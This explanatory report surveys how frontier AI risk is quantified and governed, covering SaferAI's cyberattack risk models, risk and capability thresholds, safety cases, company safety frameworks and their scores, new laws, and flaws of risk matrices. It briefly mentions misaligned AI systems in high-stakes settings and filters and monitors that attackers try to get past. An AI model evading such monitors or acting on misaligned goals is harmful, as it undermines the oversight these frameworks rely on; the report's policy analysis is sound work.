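SaferAI published its method and its cyberattack models in two companion reports. To choose which attacks to study, the team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities. That was far too many to model, so the team favored realistic attacks with a historical record, removed near-duplicates and kept nine. These range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to an elite state hacking unit stealing secrets.

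They then broke each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They split the chance of success by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. The attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each tactic, given success at the one before.

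To set a baseline, the researchers used police data, incident reports and security companies' statistics to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. In one check, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities given to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test was clever, but it involved one reviewer and shows only that he could spot planted errors.

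The team then linked AI test scores to real-world attacks, using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, 40 real software vulnerabilities from schemes that pay people to report them. For each of a sample of tasks of varying difficulty, experts considered what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They estimated, for example, how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers as a group and estimated again.

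Estimating risk with quantified models takes a lot of work. A single ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set came to 50 estimates per expert. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

Finally, a computer combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculated the yearly damage, then repeated this many times. The results give a probability for each range of damage. A company could then state how confident it was that a model with a given test score would cause more than, say, $1 billion of damage a year.

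### What the nine cyberattack models found

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One was the best available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI system solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

With the 2025 systems, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the amateur phishing scenario had the largest proportional increase. This result is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers. Total risk was significantly higher still with the hypothetical model, which is probably now the more relevant case because AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025.

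Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the drop came from the assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another part was an artefact, because the estimated ranges with AI were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowered the average.

No single factor explained the increases. The researchers calculated each factor's share of an increase from the logarithm of its change, which works because the factors multiply. In the invented terrorism example, the success rate doubled and the number of attempts rose by half, for a threefold increase overall. The success rate therefore accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 63% of the increase, and the number of attempts accounts for the other 37%. In the cyber models, the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. Averaged across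 the scenarios, AI helped attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but the results varied a lot.

The biggest weakness is the source of the numbers. Human experts estimated AI's effects for only one of the nine risk models, the one for ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

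On the ransomware model that both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Those gaps multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human estimates also had flaws, since one expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

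The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences, both of which could make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, because the experts may have given too little weight to rare, enormous attacks and the method can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has imagined. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published them so that critics could point to the particular number they dispute.

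### From cybercrime to rarer harms

Cybercrime is the easiest risk to start with because it happens every day. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same basic formula of attempts, success and harm to compare the limits set by different AI companies. It takes global cybercrime damage to be about $500 billion a year, from an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024.

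A threshold defined as a percentage increase in harm depends heavily on the baseline. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises the question of whether a 10% rise in cybercrime should trigger safeguards. That rise would be $50 billion a year on the global estimate and $1.66 billion on the FBI's figure.

Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a company releases its model. They assign a value of 1 to public access through the company's own servers, a value below 1 to access for vetted users, and a value potentially above 1 to release of the model's files, since anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. In the invented terrorism example, applying a value of 0.5 for vetted access to the 40 added deaths would reduce them to 20. The researchers chose the values for illustration, so a company could not yet use them to justify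 a release. When they tried to apply the method to biological weapons, they concluded there was too little evidence to support a number.

GovAI has also estimated the risk from computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. In a pilot survey for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, it asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite-level methods of attack. If that ability were widely available, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Worms have a much thinner record than phishing, so these figures depend more on judgement. It is less clear whether anyone can make such estimates for a harm with no record at all.

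The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods, but there is no agreed standard yet for them to follow. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what those methods are.

### How much risk to accept

An estimate of risk is much more useful when there is a limit to compare it to. The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

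Under British nuclear guidance, a risk of death becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the guidance also has a lower limit of 1 in a million, below which a risk is "broadly acceptable". In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this principle vague, and some say it makes companies too cautious.

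Regulators often set separate limits for different death tolls. A rule might allow accidents that kill at least 10 people once every 1,000 years, but accidents that kill at least 1,000 people only once every million years. This lets regulators be especially strict about catastrophes, which a single limit on expected deaths can't do.

These limits don't transfer directly to AI policy, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour or a plant-year. If each model were allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, 20 models with independent risks could create a total risk of roughly 1 in 500 a year. Companies that each met the limit could therefore together create a risk that the public would not have accepted.

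Quantified models are also only part of how other industries stay safe. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. An engineer may have to show, for example, that a system withstands a specified accident, however unlikely. AI developers can rarely offer such guarantees because they don't understand well enough how their models work.

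One way to act on the estimates is to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and decide in advance what happens in each tier. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest labels such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", backed by numbers. They recommend assigning a tier before a model's main training begins and reviewing it up to and after release. They think numbers suit cyber risk, but doubt that anyone can yet estimate how severe a loss of control over AI would be. For such risks, they would define tiers by how much of a harmful scenario has come true, or by capability thresholds if that is impossible too.

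### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds better in principle because these concern the harm itself, but they think risk estimates are too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and use those capabilities as the main trigger for action. They say other considerations should also influence where the capability thresholds are set. If risk estimates become more reliable, the risk threshold can play a more direct part in decisions.

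Suppose, in the invented terrorism example, that a regulator will accept at most 15 added deaths a year from this kind of attack, and that experts have estimated the effects of models that can solve increasingly difficult tasks.

| Hardest test task the model can solve | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2% | 20 | 0 |
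| Easy | 11 | 2% | 22 | 2 |
| Medium | 12 | 2.5% | 30 | 10 |
| Hard | 15 | 4% | 60 | 40 |

The capability threshold goes at the hard tasks because a model that solves them exceeds the limit, while one that solves only medium tasks stays within it. Staff can then test each new model against the threshold without repeating the whole analysis. A company that releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down, though a limit of 15 deaths may sound callous. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

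The threshold is sensitive to the estimates behind it. If medium tasks implied a success rate of 3% instead of 2.5%, the model would add 16 deaths, and the threshold would have to move down to medium tasks. A company with a medium-level model ready for release would have an incentive to prefer the lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the main arguments against risk thresholds. Touzet and colleagues suggest, as one option, that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset limits.

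## The view that capability thresholds and written safety arguments should decide

Most frontier AI companies decide whether to release a model by testing it for specific dangerous capabilities, such as giving an amateur enough help to make a biological weapon, rather than by estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If a model has such a capability, the company adds safeguards, argues in writing that the model is safe enough to release, or does both. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy.

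### From a test score to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) is a good example of the procedure. Staff work out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one, they identify the smallest set of abilities the model would need, which they call a Critical Capability Level. For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

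Staff test a new frontier model before its first external release, and test later versions if they seem meaningfully more capable. They try to give the model the same tools and computing time that real attackers would. They also set an alert threshold below the critical level, because models may improve before the next full assessment.

Suppose experts think that a model that solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks would reach the critical level, and that models could improve by up to 15 percentage points between assessments. The company would set its alert at 65%. A model that scored 50% could be released with ordinary safeguards, while experts would examine one that scored 70% more closely. A model that scored 90% would need stronger safeguards, tests of those safeguards and a written safety argument before the public could use it. These numbers are invented, and Google DeepMind's framework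 gives none.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it requires safeguards during development as well.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review for SaferAI, reports that Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated hack of a large, well-defended company. Meta then describes how each could happen and which abilities a model would need. It promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios.

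### Why companies prefer to test capabilities

The main argument for capability thresholds is that capabilities are easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe. A company can give a model 40 hacking problems and count the ones it solves, but it can't release the same model a thousand times to see how often a catastrophe follows. Koessler and colleagues accept this argument even though they consider limits on risk better in principle. Thresholds also help with planning. Security engineers may need months to prepare for a new capability, and with a threshold they know what work to finish before a model reaches it.

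Setting a capability threshold still requires an estimate of risk. Somebody has to decide that one level of ability is dangerous and the level below it isn't, and that decision depends on how likely severe harm would be at each level. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by "additional expected harm", which depends on both probability and severity, but gives no figure for either.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. A model that fails every test in a set is probably below the threshold, but once a model passes them all, staff have to argue about what the tests missed. In a February note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was a threshold at the time. But the company wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than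 we would like".

The thresholds can be hard to define, too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, includes a threshold for automated AI research, which models could reach by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by doubling the rate of AI progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

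Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it explained that the definition refers to the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady overall rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

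### Safety cases

A company that wants to release a model above a threshold needs a reason to believe the model is safe. Some companies write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a safety case for frontier AI is usually an argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm.

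In an invented example, a company wants to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its main claim is that the release won't make such an attack significantly more likely. It supports that with three narrower claims:

- Filters block dangerous requests. Fifty experts spent 2,000 hours trying to get round them, and none found a method that worked on every question.
- Monitors catch people who get past the filters. In a drill, they spotted 19 of 20 simulated attackers within a day.
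- Thieves can't copy the model's files and strip out the filters. An outside security firm tried for a month and failed.

A reviewer can challenge each claim. The experts may have been less persistent than a real terrorist, the simulated attackers may each have used only one account, and the security firm may not have tried to bribe an employee.

The hardest step in a safety argument is deciding whether the evidence shows that a model is safe enough. If monitors miss 1 attacker in 20, the remaining risk depends on how many people try, a number that quantified models estimate. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for any model that reaches a critical level, and its reviewers may consider how often people have attempted similar misuse, which means judging likelihood without putting a number on it.

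Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each of its thresholds. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but says no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet.

### Anthropic's move from safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required controls. If the company couldn't put the controls in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

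A year later, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of the tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the time between assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality.

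On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table covers three of the policy's four thresholds, and the fourth concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
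|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protections or better, including filters, vetted exemptions and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and propose early-detection measures to policymakers | A similar argument that covers well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
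| A model automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and check Claude's behaviour systematically | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

The stronger security in the second row is roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and is meant to stop even state-backed attackers from stealing a model's files. Anthropic previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments.

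Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models, as well as internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic describes the evidence, the safeguards and the risk that remains. It also explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and it has to report cases in which its safeguards differed from those it had described.

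The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that no company can keep catastrophic risk low by itself. If Anthropic paused while developers with weaker safeguards continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

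Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any threshold with consequences a developer wants to avoid creates this incentive, including a limit on expected deaths.

Critics object that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that had publicly promised to pause would face intense scrutiny if it broke the promise and would send governments a strong warning if it kept it. A Risk Report in which the company called the risk unacceptable but justified release anyway would get much less attention. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises but not the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges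 its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favorably. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them, and Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody will keep. They also welcome the new policy's coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

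Anthropic has since partly addressed the concern about self-reporting. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need.

The rewrite gives up much of what made thresholds attractive. An outsider could once predict, at least on paper, what Anthropic would do when a model crossed a threshold, but now mostly learns afterwards why Anthropic went ahead. Anthropic still promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do, but its promises to delay development or release depend on how capable and how well safeguarded its competitors' models are. For example, if Anthropic is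 clearly ahead with a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### What the frameworks borrow from corporate practice

Google DeepMind follows the ISO 31000 process almost step by step. Its staff identify risks, assess inherent risk, apply safeguards, assess residual risk and decide whether to accept it. But they assess inherent risk by how close a model is to a capability threshold, not by how likely and severe the harm would be. The last step requires an "acceptable level" of residual risk, but the framework sets no numerical limit.

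ISO 31000 lets organisations take risks to pursue opportunities, and AI companies also take risks for this reason. Anthropic compares risks with benefits in its Risk Reports. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of releasing a model's files publicly outweigh the risks. Neither company's framework includes a method for weighing risks against benefits.

Several companies sort harms or models into tiers. Google DeepMind separates significant harm from severe harm, and version 3.1 of its safety framework added lower "tracked" thresholds for some kinds of significant harm. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, comes closest to a conventional risk matrix. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high.

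Companies vary widely in how many deaths they count as severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI, the developer of Grok, sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

Few companies put one person in charge of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and makes sure it has enough resources. Nine of the twelve companies SaferAI reviewed had no similar position.

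Many large companies divide risk work into three lines of defence. Managers who run the business are responsible for its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's officer is supposed to make decisions or to challenge them. Version 3.4 of the policy leaves this unclear, because the officer both approves deployments and interprets the policy that governs them, which is the kind of overlap the three lines are largely meant to prevent.

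OpenAI splits these roles more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses residual risk and advises management, which makes the decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. But management can decide without consulting the advisory group. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, was the only company in the SaferAI review with a management committee dedicated to AI risk.

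Internal audit is rarer still. Seven of the twelve frameworks didn't mention it, while Microsoft's falls under the company's independent internal audit. G42 promises a yearly external audit of its compliance. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could therefore confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without assessing whether its conclusion was right.

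The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's one-paragraph section on governance as thin. Version 2.0, from 2025, named three internal councils, but the current version refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell who accepts the risk.

Stelling and colleagues also looked for practices that are standard in other high-risk industries and found most of them missing. None of the twelve companies stated how probable a given harm must be to become unacceptable. OpenAI and xAI put numbers on severe harm but not on its likelihood. A complete risk tolerance would include both, for example a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

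The reviewers found no measurable targets for safeguards either, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a filter may succeed. Eight companies had no process for discovering unknown kinds of risk, and the other four barely mentioned the subject. This is a serious gap in an approach built on thresholds, because staff can't set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of.

### NVIDIA's 1-to-64 score

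The chipmaker NVIDIA combines a conventional risk score with its AI framework. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Assessors choose a value for each of the five factors.

| Factor | Low values | Middle values | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
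| Frequency | 1: very low probability | 2: low; 3: medium | 4: high |
| Duration | 0.5: transient | 1: intermittent | 2: permanent |
| Speed of onset | 0.5: gradual | 1: rapid | 2: instantaneous |
| Detectability | 0.5: easy to detect | 1: hard to detect | 2: latent |
| Predictability | 0.5: localised | 1: uniform | 2: random |

NVIDIA defines "severity" as duration plus speed of onset, and no factor in its risk score measures how many people are harmed. A hazard that kills a million people can therefore get the same score as one that crashes a photo app. If the first is very unlikely, permanent, instantaneous, latent and random, it scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. If the second is frequent, intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and uniform, it also scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16.

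A less serious hazard can also score much higher than a more serious one. A bug that often deletes somebody's only copy of a photo, instantly, at random and with no warning sign, gets the maximum score of 64. A very unlikely engineered pandemic might score 1 × (2 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 12.

The frequency scale makes this worse because "very low" and "high" have no numerical definitions, and going from one to the other only quadruples the score. If "very low" meant 1 in 100,000 and "high" meant 1 in 10, a "high" risk would be 10,000 times as probable as a "very low" one.

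Simkin and colleagues argue that relative levels of risk across models matter more than exact scores, which is reasonable for a company with a wide range of products. But the score can put risks in the wrong order, so relative levels aren't reliable either. The framework's template for disinformation starts with a risk score of 49, which the formula can't produce (the nearest possible value is 48), and three safeguards then bring it down to 5.

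An earlier step in NVIDIA's process provides better protection for frontier models. Staff first rate each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and keep the highest of the three ratings. A frontier model gets a 5 automatically, so it needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. The 1-to-64 score is part of the detailed assessment. NVIDIA wasn't developing any frontier models when it issued the framework in August 2025, so the score hadn't yet been used to decide whether to release one.

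NVIDIA also keeps a repository of potential hazards, similar to a risk register and drawn partly from public incident databases. Simkin and colleagues consider it suitable for models with known uses and well-defined capabilities. For frontier models, they would add stress tests against extreme but plausible scenarios.

### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". They gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

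| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
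| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** |
| **Ceiling** | **51%** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **28%** |

The "ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion. The governance ceiling is 75%, far above the median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could greatly improve their governance by copying methods that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used for years. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 28%, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet.

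The 28% figure is probably too low. It is the same as OpenAI's score, yet Meta scored higher than OpenAI on risk tolerance, and G42 scored far higher on defining how secure a model must be. A company that combined the best of all three would score above 28%. The contrast with governance may well remain after a correction, but the medians alone don't establish it, since all four medians are between 16% and 21%.

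Several of the scores are also out of date. The reviewers used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's and the August 2025 version of xAI's. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't account for Risk Reports or the loss of the pause commitment.

SaferAI's criteria come from a framework that some of the same researchers had adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Using them assumes that good practice in those industries is also good practice for AI. A company that uses capability thresholds because it distrusts probability estimates will lose marks for not stating a probability, although whether companies should state one is in dispute. The reviewers disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

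Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments rather than their practices. A company with strong but unpublished practices would score badly, and one with impressive promises might not keep them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The reviewers also checked whether a company had a threshold, but not whether it was set at a sensible level.

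Comparing successive versions of one framework avoids some of these problems. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its commitments and dropped a promise that outside testers would check its safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 described accelerated AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates", a vaguer wording that version 3.1 keeps. Neither company clearly explained its changes, whereas Anthropic explained its rewrite at length.

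### What the law requires

Until recently these frameworks were voluntary promises, but European and American lawmakers have started to give them legal force. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. For the main systemic risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must then explain how they use the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, a division that closely resembles the three lines of defence.

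METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers. That could give regulators some warning if companies estimate honestly.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public releases. A company faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. California allows developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

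Some companies have responded by writing a second document for regulators. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) introduced its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May, but calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The new framework has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a risk counts as systemic under the framework if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 100 people could therefore be a systemic risk under the *Frontier Governance Framework* without meeting the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for severe harm, which is far higher.

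Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. A company that promised to pause at a defined threshold and didn't would clearly have broken its promise, but a prosecutor would struggle to show a violation if the company had written only that it "may consider" a pause.

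## Whether a matrix can rank rare and extreme harms correctly

Even a matrix used only for screening has to rank larger risks above smaller ones. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox, the risk analyst Talbot was answering, used the mathematics of the grid rather than case studies to examine whether a matrix can do this. He took the true size of a risk to be its probability multiplied by its consequence. He advised organisations to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them.

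Cox's first complaint is poor resolution. He estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Much of this comes from range compression, in which risks of very different sizes share a rating, so a manager cannot use the matrix to choose between them.

Reversed rankings are worse, because they lead managers to prioritize the wrong risk. Krisper (2021) retells an example from Cox in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible and the ten-pound spill as marginal or critical. The first risk is therefore rated medium and the second high, although the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week and the second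 only ten.

In Krisper's own example, the scoring ranks a rare, large leak below a frequent, small one. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying these gives the car 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks more oil, at 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the ranking error is larger than the paper claims.

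Companies both underrate and overrate rare events, though underrating them is the more worrying error for catastrophic AI risk. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on chemical-plant safety, describes corporate matrices that rated rare, severe accidents too high and led to demands for safeguards that may not have been warranted.

Cox also argues that ratings are a poor guide to spending. Suppose a company has $1 million for safeguards. It could spend the money on a red risk with an expected loss of $10 million a year and reduce that loss by 2%, saving $200,000 a year. Or it could halve a yellow risk with an expected loss of $3 million a year, saving $1.5 million a year. A company that put the red risk first because of its rating would choose the option that saves less. Talbot would reply that nobody should use a matrix this way, and Cox would presumably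 agree.

Finally, the inputs are subjective. When an event's consequences are uncertain, nobody can objectively assign it a severity category, and two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. For example, an AI-assisted attack might kill nobody or 100,000 people. If one assessor rates the typical outcome and another rates the worst plausible outcome, their ratings will differ even if they believe the same things about the attack.

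Wall (2011), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, adds in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a matrix omits how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. He simulates the cost of earthquakes over 20 years. Given the same probabilities, an official who regards any cost above 20 (in the example's units) as a loss would find the risk significant, but one whose threshold is above about 27.8 would not.

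This objection also applies to Cox's measure of risk, which multiplies probability by consequence. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is equal to the certain loss of 1,000 lives. Regulators who set stricter limits for accidents with higher death tolls don't treat those as equal, so a matrix could break Cox's rules and still reflect what the public wants.

### Cox's three rules

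Cox asked what conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst errors. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proofs. The matrix has probability and consequence scales that both run from 0 to 1, and its cells are green, yellow or red.

Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. A matrix that fails this test seems to be of little use. Less obviously, the rule also implies that a green cell can't share an edge with a red one.

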